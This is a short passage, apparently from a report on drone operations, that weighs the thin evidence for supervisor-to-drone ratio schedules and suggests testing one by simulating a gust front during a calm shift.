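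Little direct evidence supports any particular schedule of ratios. The radar experiment with 4, 8 and 16 targets supports the general idea that having fewer targets can prevent a decline, but it didn't include weather or flying aircraft. A company could test its own schedule by simulating a gust front during a calm shift and counting how many simulated drones the supervisor landed in time.
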